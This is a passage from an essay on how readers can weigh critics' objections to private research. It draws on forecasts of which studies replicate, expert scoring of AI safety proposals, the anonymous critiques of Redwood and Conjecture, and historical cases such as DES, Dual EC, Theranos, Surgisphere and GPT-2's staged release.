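It also matters who decides what counts as right. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of a successful replication and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous definition pools the old and new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. A critic who says a result "won't hold up" without choosing a definition beforehand can probably find one later under which it didn't.

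Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, tested two ways of forecasting whether findings would replicate. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, in which people trade assets whose value depends on whether a finding replicates, so the price can be read as a probability. The repliCATS project had groups discuss each claim before combining their estimates. Together the two projects covered 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues could check the forecasts against only 37 replications. The markets had a median accuracy of 73% and the discussion groups 68%, or roughly 27 and 25 correct out of 37. That difference is far too small to show that markets work better. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, both methods would rank the one that replicated higher about 76% of the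 time.

The program's press release, the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives accuracies of 76% and 78%, the upper ends of the two ranges in the paper's abstract. It also seems to attach them to the wrong methods. Even professional researchers of research credibility can publish a summary that is more favorable than the paper.

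Less expert judges also do better than chance. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a psychology PhD to predict from short descriptions whether 27 prominent findings would replicate (*Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 2020). The participants were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. Of the judges discussed here, they were the most like the reader of a company's blog post.

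A judge's accuracy gives a likelihood ratio if the judge is equally good at spotting sound and unsound findings. A judge who is right 73% of the time then objects to 73% of unsound findings and 27% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio of an objection is 73/27, or about 2.7.

| Judges | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople with a short description | 59% | 1.4 |
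| Laypeople also told the strength of the evidence | 67% | 2.0 |
| Discussion groups in SCORE | 68% | 2.1 |
| Prediction markets in SCORE | 73% | 2.7 |

The invented ratio of 3 in the earlier examples is therefore a little higher than a market of forecasters achieved. If a reader starts with a 30% chance that a private result is flawed, an objection as good as the market's raises it to 54%, and one as good as a layperson's raises it to 38%. A lone critic should usually get less weight than the market, because combining many people's estimates cancels some of their mistakes. But critics choose their targets, and one who speaks up only when very sure may do better than forecasters who had to judge whatever they were given.

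Forecasts are also a poor substitute for checking. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concluded that markets can predict replications to some extent but that replicating a study is much more informative. Automated judges did worse than people in SCORE. The three systems in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) produced scores that roughly followed the spread of human judgments but could not separate the findings that replicated from those that didn't.

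### Experts on AI safety proposals

Social science may be unusually easy to judge by intuition, since everyone has a lifetime's experience of people. Few readers have similar experience with unreleased AI models. The closest evidence from AI safety is about judging research plans rather than results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 AI-written proposals. Each researcher scored proposals alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

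Before any discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement with researchers outside the conversation, which was 49% afterwards. It rose to 68% only for judgments where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

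The 77% figure therefore applies to clear cases. When a critic calls a whole research program unpromising, the program is usually a contested one, so the 53% figure is a better guide to whether another expert would agree.

The judges also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion with such limited resources. The objection is fair, though many people probably spend even less time reading a blog post before they criticize it.

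A reader might also ask a chatbot to referee a dispute. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by as much as 25 percentage points, so anyone who tries this should at least ask twice, once with the critic's case first and once with the company's first.

### Agreement and being right

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so nobody knows which were better. The scores measure agreement with experts, and it takes an extra assumption to get from there to accuracy. Suppose that each pair does contain a better proposal, that two researchers each pick it with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

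rate of agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. So experts who seem to agree no more often than chance may still know something, and averaging many of their judgments could reveal it.

But the formula gives the same 77% for two researchers who are right only 13% of the time. It also assumes that the researchers' judgments are independent, which is doubtful. All ten came from a single fellowship program or a single research center, and people who train together can pick up the same mistaken ideas. If they had all learned the same bad rule for judging proposals, they could agree every time and still always be wrong. A model that judged the proposals correctly would then get a terrible score.

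Disagreement is often easier to interpret, because people can explain it. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix those mistakes. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. When an outside critic and a company disagree for reasons like the last two, the critic may have read everything correctly and still have given readers little reason to change their minds.

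### Judging a single critic

Nobody seems to have measured which features of a published critique of AI safety work predict whether it is right. But the research above supports some of the usual cues better than others.

A scored record of a critic's past predictions is the best cue in principle, because it measures how often the critic has been right. But few critics have one, and short records are easy to overrate. Someone guessing at random on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven right. The record should also include work the critic expected to hold up, because otherwise a critic who attacks everything could accumulate many successes.

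The evidence that expertise helps is weaker than most people would expect, at least for predicting replications. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared beginners with more experienced participants, who judged 100 claims from research done in haste during a crisis, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Expertise can still be useful in AI. Someone who has run hacking tests may know that a single attempt is too few, and can explain why in a way that others can check. A reader should give weight to that explanation and little to the person's job title.

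TASTE provides some support for giving more weight to a confident critic, but only after the critic has discussed the work with someone who might disagree. Before the discussions, even strongly confident judgments agreed with other researchers' judgments only 59% of the time.

A critic who makes specific, falsifiable claims plausibly deserves more weight, because someone can show those claims to be wrong. That gives the critic a reason to be careful and gives the reader something to look up. Other things being equal, though, a specific claim is less likely to be true than a vague one, since there are more ways for it to be false. "The testers allowed one attempt" is easier to get wrong than "the testing was inadequate".

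If a critic gets a different number from the same data, the company's conclusion may still be sound. The Center for Open Science describes a SCORE study in which at least five analysts independently re-analyzed each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the re-analyses closely matched the original result, but 74% reached the same conclusion. The center also reports that different measures of credibility are only weakly related, so failing one check is limited evidence that a paper would fail another.

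Incentives help a reader guess which way someone is likely to err. A company's researchers may own its shares, and its critics may work for a rival, want an audience or have a policy to promote. But almost everyone who knows enough to criticize frontier AI research has some interest in the outcome, so a reader who dismissed every interested party would have almost nobody left to listen to. It is more useful to notice when people say something that goes against their interests.

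Readers can also check whether the critic contacted the authors beforehand and corrected mistakes afterwards. Only indirect evidence supports either cue. The misreadings in TASTE suggest that contact would prevent some errors. Corrections are ambiguous, because a critic who makes many of them is listening but also got a lot wrong at first. Two critiques from 2023 show in fair detail how contact and correction work in AI safety.

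### The anonymous critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

In spring 2023, anonymous authors calling themselves Omega published a post about the nonprofit Redwood Research in their series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They described themselves as one senior and one junior technical researcher and said that signing their names would be professionally unwise. They also warned readers not to assume they were completely unbiased or had nothing to gain.

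Omega mainly alleged that Redwood had produced too little for its money. Redwood had received about $21 million, nearly all from Open Philanthropy, though a third of that was for running a shared office. Omega also alleged that Redwood had too few experienced machine learning researchers, that its close ties to its funder might have weakened oversight, and that it treated some staff badly.

Redwood had not published much of its research, so its best work might have been private. Omega responded in the post that some of its reviewers had seen unpublished work and that the published work was generally better, but readers could not check that claim. When critics rely on private evidence, readers should be as cautious as they would be with a company that does the same.

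Redwood saw a draft and sent corrections before publication. It also privately disputed Omega's statement that Redwood's leaders did not see work culture and diversity as priorities, and Omega noted the disagreement in the post. The most detailed reply in the comments came from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood and so had some stake in its reputation. Steinhardt argued that Omega's method would make any ambitious program look bad in its early years, and that Redwood had failed in execution, not in its choice of problem. He also defended the ability of one of Redwood's leaders. Omega revised the section on the failed project, and some contributors said they now thought better of that leader.

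Omega made several other changes within a few days. It clarified how much of the money had gone to Redwood's own work and which organizations made a fair comparison. It also removed a complaint about an incident after learning that the incident had not happened at the office Redwood ran. Omega wrote in the comments that the post had taken at least 50 hours and that a few outside readers would have caught some of the problems. For the next post, it asked a small group of experienced researchers to read the draft.

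That post, added to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* in June, was much harsher. It was about Conjecture, a for-profit start-up in London that had raised about $10 million. Omega called the company's research low quality, argued that it had hired too fast, and alleged that Conjecture and its chief executive had misrepresented themselves to funders and officials. Omega also advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to hold back until the company had dealt with these concerns. Omega left out details of some of the alleged misrepresentation because its sources had asked for confidentiality, and admitted that this made it difficult for Conjecture to respond.

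Conjecture had seen a draft of the post, and Omega published Conjecture's reply in full. The company called the post a "hit piece" and refused to answer it line by line. It complained that Omega had obscured the details of private conversations, that some criticisms were out of date, and that most of the content came from confidential discussions with funders in 2022. But it agreed that its research output had been weak, and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. It offered to debate its critics and suggested they rewrite the post as a set of questions.

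Omega declined both suggestions, answering that more than 90% of the post came from public information and its own impressions. It did remove a reference to one private conversation and some figures about growth plans. It also softened the tone and made clearer that the chief executive had publicly acknowledged an old mistake. After publication, it made its advice about working at Conjecture more precise, described who might be a good fit there, and encouraged readers to check its account of the alleged misrepresentation with other people. Omega later conceded in a comment that it should have been more explicit that part of its skepticism came from the staff's limited research record.

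Omega's critics also revised their views. One reader objected that Omega was far too confident for an outsider and that its advice against joining Conjecture was unjustified. Another asked which of Omega's claims were false. By the end of the exchange, the first reader accepted that the advice was appropriate and objected only to its wording.

The two sides disagreed less about the quality of past research than their tone suggested, and Conjecture's admission is better evidence of that quality than anything Omega wrote. Outsiders still can't tell whether the allegation of misrepresentation is true. Conjecture's failure to rebut it in detail should count for very little, because Conjecture can't rebut an incident that the accuser won't identify.

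Omega's anonymity also caused an argument. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepts that anonymous criticism can be useful for whistleblowing but calls its use here an obvious route to abuse, and its author wanted Omega to disclose its funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. Disclosure would have helped readers judge Omega's motives, but in such a small field it might also have revealed who wrote the critiques. Another reader wrote in *Omega's Shortform* that he disagreed quite strongly with both critiques, but he still wanted more people to scrutinize these organizations and offered to comment on future drafts. It is probably sensible to treat anonymity as irrelevant to claims that anyone can check, such as the size of a grant, and as a serious weakness in claims that depend on the author's word.

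### When nobody answers

Both organizations responded to Omega in some form, but many authors never respond to their critics. A 2010 *BMJ* study by Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 350 of the journal's own research papers and the online letters about them. For 105 of the papers (30%), readers had raised a substantive criticism, which the study defined as a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. The authors replied in only 47 of those cases (45%).

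Two editors rated the severity of each criticism, and the average was the same whether or not the authors had replied. Authors were apparently no more likely to ignore a serious criticism than a mild one. The study did not establish which criticisms were correct, so it can't show whether authors avoid the ones they can't answer. Still, silence was common even among medical researchers who were free to speak and whose journal publishes replies. A reply may not resolve the dispute either, since the critics were much less satisfied with the replies than the editors were.

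Company researchers are often less free to answer critics, which makes their silence weaker evidence that a critic is right. A confidentiality agreement may bar them from discussing a test, or a lawyer may have told them to say nothing during a dispute. If authors who can speak freely answer 80% of mistaken criticisms and 40% of correct ones, they leave 20% of mistaken criticisms and 60% of correct ones unanswered. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 30% chance that the critic is right to 56%. If three-quarters of authors are barred from replying and the rest reply at the same rates as before, silence follows 90% of correct criticisms and 80% of mistaken ones, and the same 30% rises only to about 33%.

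These rates are invented, but a reader can often tell which situation is closer to the real one. If a company's staff are arguing with other critics about the same paper, they are evidently free to discuss at least some of it, so it is more telling if they skip one objection. The type of criticism matters too. A company bound by secrecy may be unable to prove that its monitor works, but it can nearly always correct a critic who has misquoted its report.

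### Whether to show the authors a draft

Critics can reduce the problem by asking for a response before they publish. Redwood's corrections reached Omega in time to improve the first public version, which is probably the only one most readers saw. Sharing an advance copy also lets the reply appear beside the accusation, as Conjecture's did. If the researchers have two weeks to check a list of factual claims and dispute none of them, readers can be somewhat more confident in those claims, though perhaps not in the critic's interpretation.

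Critics also have good reasons not to give a company advance notice. It gives the company time to prepare a publicity campaign, threaten legal action or work out who the critic's sources are, which is a real danger for an employee who wants to report misconduct. The company may offer private information on condition that the critic keeps it secret, and the critic then has to publish a conclusion without being able to show the reason for it. Delay can also be harmful if the research concerns a model already in use.

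Critics have more reason to share a draft with the company when they are criticizing the research itself than when they are criticizing how it was reported. The answer to a criticism of the research may be in a log that only the company can read, whereas the company can fix a reporting problem at any time by publishing more. Sending the company only the factual claims, with a short deadline, and publishing any reply would catch most misreadings without giving it control over the conclusions.

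## Cases of mistaken dismissal and mistaken praise

Critics of private research often never learn whether they were right, but in a few disputes the private facts came out later. In those disputes, we can see who was wrong and what a careful outsider could have noticed at the time. Two involve the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes. Outsiders suspected it of hiding a weakness in a published standard in the 1970s and again in 2007. They were wrong the first time and, as far as anyone can tell, right the second.

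### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's design became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The complete procedure was public, but the reasons for its design were not, and the NSA had advised IBM.

DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits (ones and zeros) using a secret 56-bit key. In each of 16 rounds, it mixes half of the block with part of the key and looks up the result in eight tables called *S-boxes*, each of which turns six bits into four. Without these tables, simple algebra could break the cipher.

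Anyone could read the tables, but no outsider knew why those numbers had been chosen. Many people suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages without the key. In the popular version of the story, the NSA had secretly changed IBM's tables to create one.

The explanation came out in stages. Biham and Shamir (1990) described a new kind of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results within each pair. Mixing in the key affects both messages identically, so its effect cancels out of the comparison. If a table tends to turn one particular difference into another, the attacker can follow the likely differences from round to round and work back to the key.

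Biham and Shamir's attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC, and it was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds. They later extended it to the full 16 rounds of the real cipher, but the attacker would have to choose about 160 trillion messages and get the target's own machine to encrypt them.

Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. For each table, 32 pairs of inputs have any given difference, and one of IBM's rules was that no more than eight of those pairs could produce the same difference in the output. An attacker's chance of predicting the change is therefore at most 8/32, or 1/4, for each table. If the tables behave independently, the chance of predicting the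 changes in *n* of them is at most (1/4)ⁿ, which is less than one in a trillion when *n* is 20.

IBM kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because explaining them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

Coppersmith acknowledged that he was defending his own work. But anyone can check whether the published tables obey his rules, and outsiders had already worked out several of the rules from the tables. It is harder to check that IBM's team knew of the attack in 1974. Biham and Shamir also say so in their book, but they learned it from Coppersmith. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the tables resisted the attack this well without their designers knowing about it.

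Other critics had complained that the key was too short, and they were right. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, so anyone could estimate how long a machine of a given speed would take to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days.

To argue that the DES key was too short, critics needed only its published length and a guess about future computers. The suspicion that the cipher's tables hid a trap door rested mostly on IBM's silence about their design. A reader in 1980 couldn't have known how good IBM's reason for silence was, because the reason was secret too. The best evidence available against a trap door was that the tables were public and nobody had found one, and this evidence grew a little stronger with each year of failed attacks.

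### The random-number generator with a skeleton key

Encryption depends on numbers that nobody else can guess. A computer usually starts with a small amount of true randomness and uses a formula to stretch it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who learns the formula's internal state can calculate the rest of the series, including any numbers used as secret keys.

In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four such formulas. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short), came from the NSA, although the standard listed only two NIST employees as its authors.

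Dual EC uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015) that the danger lies in how someone chose them. A designer can pick P and then use a secret number to calculate Q from it. The calculation is easy, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the secret number from P and Q is practically impossible. With that number and a short piece of output, the designer could work out the generator's internal state and predict everything that followed, while nobody else could.

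NIST was warned repeatedly that something was wrong with the generator. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that its output was not quite random. Two Dutch researchers improved on this result in May and concluded that the generator was insecure, but NIST approved it in June. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly that whoever had chosen the generator's constants could hold a secret key for predicting its output.

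Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, explained the problem to a wider audience and advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. He wrote that the NSA might have the secret numbers, or one of its employees might, or perhaps nobody did. He was puzzled because the back door seemed too obvious to be deliberate, and the generator was about a thousand times slower than its rivals, too slow for anyone to choose willingly. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard.

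In September 2013 The New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Dozens of commercial software libraries also turned out to include the generator, and it was the default in one sold by RSA Security. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. Schneier had been right about the danger but wrong to think that nobody would use the generator. NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014) removed it.

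Emails released in 2014 showed that ten years earlier John Kelsey of NIST had asked the crucial question of where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was in essence the public half of a key whose other half was private. He added that Q could be generated without creating such a key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he hadn't understood why this mattered. In an outside review, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology urged the institute to hire more experts and be prepared to reject the NSA's advice.

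The case against the NSA is very strong but not complete, because nobody has published the secret numbers. After the NSA's Michael Wertheimer defended the agency in an article, a group of cryptographers replied in a letter posted by Reyzin (2015) that he had never directly denied the back door. The warnings were sound in any case, since a random-number generator shouldn't have secret numbers that let someone predict its output.

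The NSA was about equally secretive in both disputes, but the critics of Dual EC had stronger evidence. Shumow and Ferguson had shown exactly how P and Q could contain a trap door, while nobody had done the same for the DES tables. NIST could also have settled the doubts about Dual EC easily by generating a new Q in a way that everyone could check. According to Kelsey, the NSA kept its own constants because existing devices used them and needed government certification. Changing the constants would have been a real problem for those devices, but a modest one compared with leaving every other user exposed.

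One earlier mistake by critics is a poor reason to ignore a later demonstration. By 2007, a reader who knew about DES might reasonably have thought that people were always accusing the NSA of planting back doors and had been wrong before, and would therefore have trusted Dual EC.

### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered airplane in December 1903. By October 1905 they were flying more than 20 miles at a time over a field near Dayton, Ohio. They then stopped flying for two and a half years, partly to protect their design while they looked for a buyer, and refused to demonstrate the airplane to customers who had not signed a contract.

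Much of the press thought the Wright brothers were bluffing. In January 1906 *Scientific American* argued that if the flights had really taken place, American reporters would have found out about them long before. This argument relied on the silence of reporters rather than of the inventors. It would have been a good argument if reporters had been watching the field, but hardly any had gone to look.

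The Wrights had also named local people who had seen them fly. *Scientific American* wrote to these witnesses, and by April their replies had changed its editors' minds. Many other doubters, especially in Europe, could have written to witnesses too, but they remained unconvinced until Wilbur flew in front of a crowd near Le Mans in August 1908.

### Theranos and stealth research

The Californian start-up Theranos announced that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, but kept its technology secret. In January 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, searched for evidence in PubMed, a large database of medical papers. He found only two articles by the company's employees, both unrelated to the claim. *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015) lists seven newspapers, magazines and websites that had covered the company.

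According to BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos’s Approach to Science*, he complained that research of this kind "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted", but he allowed that some of the ideas might be brilliant. This was a reporting criticism, in the terms used earlier, and he did not claim that the blood tests failed. By his account, as reported by The Stanford Daily, the company's lawyers then tried to persuade him to recant or soften the criticism.

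Months later, The Wall Street Journal accused Theranos of being a massive fraud (MedCity News, 2019). In 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

Ioannidis now looks right about Theranos, but the clue he found, a lack of papers, was common among health start-ups. He and his colleagues later examined 47 that had reached valuations of more than $1 billion. Healthcare Dive reports that 10 of the 18 still-private companies and 12 of the 29 that had since been sold or gone public had no highly cited medical papers, which is about 47% overall. If every fraudulent company lacked such papers and about 47% of honest ones did too, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2.1, enough to raise a 5% chance of fraud to about 10%. The missing papers were a good reason not to rely on Theranos's tests, but only weak evidence of fraud.

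Other critics in 2015 had a better reason to doubt Theranos. Dark Daily (2015) quotes an editorial by Plebani, an Italian professor of laboratory medicine, about a colleague's concern that nobody had independently evaluated the technology or could compare it with conventional tests. A hospital can make that comparison without learning anything about the machine, by taking two blood samples from each patient, sending one to the company and the other to an ordinary laboratory, and comparing the results. Theranos could therefore have had its tests checked without giving away a trade secret, so secrecy was a poor excuse for the lack of a comparison.

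### The Surgisphere papers

Theranos survived for years on private evidence, but a Covid-19 study based on private data was retracted within two weeks. *The Lancet* published the study, of the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, on May 22, 2020, when doctors were trying both drugs against Covid-19. CIDRAP News' *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reports that among more than 96,000 patients, the study found no benefit from the drugs and associated them with a higher risk of death. A small US company called Surgisphere supplied the data, supposedly from 671 hospitals on six continents. The South China Morning Post reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the British government halted trials of the drugs because of the paper.

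Some of the first critics to doubt the data worked at MORU, the Mahidol-Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, because their own trial of hydroxychloroquine had started enrolling people in Britain the day before the paper appeared, and the regulator paused it immediately afterwards. They turned out to be right, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss their criticism because of that interest.

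On May 28 more than 200 scientists and doctors signed an open letter asking where the data had come from and calling for an independent check. Critics then examined an earlier paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that also used Surgisphere's data. According to MORU, the paper implied that the company's partner hospitals in Britain and Turkey had treated more Covid-19 patients than had been hospitalized in each country at the time. Many people also doubted that a company with five employees could have assembled confidential records from around the world.

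Three of the four *Lancet* authors arranged for independent reviewers to examine the data. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients, and the reviewers withdrew. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Both journals retracted their papers on June 4, within about an hour of each other.

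A hospital database does contain confidential information, so the refusal would have been weak evidence by itself. But confidentiality could not explain why the hospitals had more patients than their countries did. Anyone with the paper and the official statistics could have checked this on the day of publication, though the journals' reviewers evidently hadn't.

The retraction removed a reason to think the drugs were dangerous. It was not evidence that they were safe or effective, though some readers may have taken it that way. Finding that out required the trials that the paper had interrupted.

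### The paper on AI and materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about the effects of AI on a company's research laboratory. According to The Decoder, he claimed that at the company, which had more than 1,000 researchers, teams that used AI outdid the others by 44% in new materials, 39% in patent filings and 17% in product innovations.

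According to Futurism, the paper won praise from two of MIT's best-known economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who called it "fantastic". The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered it. The data were private, so readers had to trust that they existed.

A reader with expertise in computational materials science noticed serious problems and took them to Acemoglu, and MIT began an internal review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on its findings. The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reported that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire study.

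The economists' praise was weak evidence that the data were real. Economists can judge whether a question is important and whether a statistical method suits it, but someone who knows how materials laboratories work is more likely to notice that the data look wrong. The Wall Street Journal attributes the paper's success partly to a culture at MIT in which people took honesty for granted. All the admirers who did so relied on the same unverified data.

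MIT's review is also private, because student privacy law and university policy prevent MIT from disclosing the outcome. Outsiders have only short statements about the investigation, and the dataset is confidential too. They still have good reason to believe the statements, since the announcement embarrassed both MIT and two of its most prominent professors. But readers can't learn from MIT which details revealed the paper's problems.

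### When more information changed the experts' minds

In late 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read two unpublished papers on how bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands had led one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin the other. Members of the public who criticized or supported the board could not read the papers. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reports that all 23 members recommended that the journals leave out key details.

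The board met again in March 2012 to read revised versions. This time it voted to publish both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The board's statement, NSABB (2012), explains that "the additional information changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". The revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, and new evidence suggested that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains.

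When the board first raised concerns, it had already read earlier versions of both papers, which were later clarified and expanded with some new data, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Moving from a summary to the full record therefore does not fully explain why the board's concerns eased. Its members also had information from outside the papers, including advice from influenza experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and security information, according to Collins (2012) in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*.

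One board member, Ken Berns, gave Holtcamp a further reason, unrelated to how dangerous the research was. The original plan had been to send the omitted details privately to scientists who needed them, but no agency was willing to run such a system. An outsider could have foreseen this problem, because in December 2011 the journal *Science* had publicly made its cooperation conditional on a written plan for sharing the details. Once it was clear there would be no plan, full publication became much more likely, whatever the papers contained.

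Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, accused the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of slanting the March meeting's agenda. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, denied it and said he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Osterholm called the security briefing useless, while other members told Patterson they had found it thorough. The members disagreed even though they had seen the same papers and heard the same briefing, so an outsider shouldn't expect access to private work to settle a dispute about how much risk is acceptable.

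Neither vote can be judged a mistake. The board was weighing a small chance of disaster against the benefits of publication, and even many years without a disaster would be consistent with either recommendation.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 is hard to judge for the same reason. In February 2019 the company announced a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI then published larger and larger versions in a *staged release*, ending with the full model that November. The harms it had feared did not occur.

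The lack of harm after GPT-2's release does not by itself show that the skeptics were right, because it has at least three possible explanations. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Comparable models had also become available by November, so releasing GPT-2 then changed little.

The outcome would be weak evidence even without these complications. Suppose OpenAI thought immediate release had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, while its critics put the chance at zero. If OpenAI was right, there was still a 95% chance of no serious harm. A reader who thought the two views equally likely and then saw a harmless release should still give OpenAI's view about a 49% chance of being right. The 5% is invented, as OpenAI never published such a probability, but the same problem affects any warning about an unlikely event.

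Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that staged release wasn't particularly useful in this case because others could easily replicate the work. The alternatives that appeared within months support her. She also thought staged release might set a useful precedent, and The Decoder compares it with Anthropic's later decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders could check her prediction by seeing whether other people built similar models, but they still can't check the charge of a publicity stunt because they can't observe OpenAI's motives.

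### Comparing the clues

In each of the six cases with a reasonably clear outcome, outsiders could find at least one clue that pointed toward the truth and another that pointed away from it.

| Case | Helpful clue | Misleading clue |
|---|---|---|
| DES tables | Years of published attacks found no trap door | The design rules were secret |
| Dual EC | Researchers showed how a skeleton key could work | A respected standards body had approved it |
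| Wright brothers | Named witnesses had seen the flights | Reporters had not written about them |
| Theranos | Nobody had independently compared its tests with ordinary ones | Prominent publications covered the company |
| Surgisphere | Patient counts exceeded national totals | Leading medical journals had published the results |
| AI and materials | A reader who knew the field found serious problems | Eminent economists praised the paper |

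Most of the misleading clues concern what other people thought or did, and most of those people had not checked the private facts either. The helpful clues mostly came from attempts to test the claim, or from the lack of an obvious test. The expert's doubts about the materials paper are a partial exception, because they became public only when the case was nearly over. In November 2024, ordinary readers had little information to help them judge the paper, except that they couldn't verify the data.

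All six cases involved secrecy, so its presence is no guide to which work was sound. The reasons for secrecy are somewhat more helpful. IBM and the Wrights had something valuable to protect, and showing it would have given it away. Theranos and the NSA could have answered the main doubt without revealing anything an honest organization would need to hide. This distinction is much easier to draw in hindsight, particularly for DES, because IBM could not explain what it was protecting without revealing it.

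### Why famous cases can't supply a base rate

Four of the six cases are of mistaken praise and two are of mistaken dismissal. This doesn't show that people trust private research too often, because writers retell the stories with surprising endings and leave out the many occasions when a company's unremarkable claim was true or a critic's obvious objection was right.

The two kinds of error also come to light at different rates. A fraud can end in a trial or a retraction, but sound research that nobody believed may run out of money before anyone recognizes its value. Suppose people make 100 mistakes of each kind, and the truth emerges in 50 cases of mistaken praise but only 10 of mistaken dismissal. Someone who collected all the known cases would wrongly conclude that mistaken praise was five times as common. Medicine's best-known reversals, such as the one over Tamiflu, are similarly unrepresentative.

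Hindsight also affects the choice of clues. If Theranos's machines had worked, historians might now describe its lack of published papers as a sensible way to protect an invention, as they do the Wrights' refusal to fly. To test whether a clue is useful, someone would have to record whether it was present in many private projects before the outcomes were known, then count how often it appeared in the sound ones and the unsound ones. Siebert and colleagues' re-analyses of European drug trials come closer to such a test than any case here, and they are a better starting point for estimating a base rate than the fall of Theranos.

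## Checking private work through structured access

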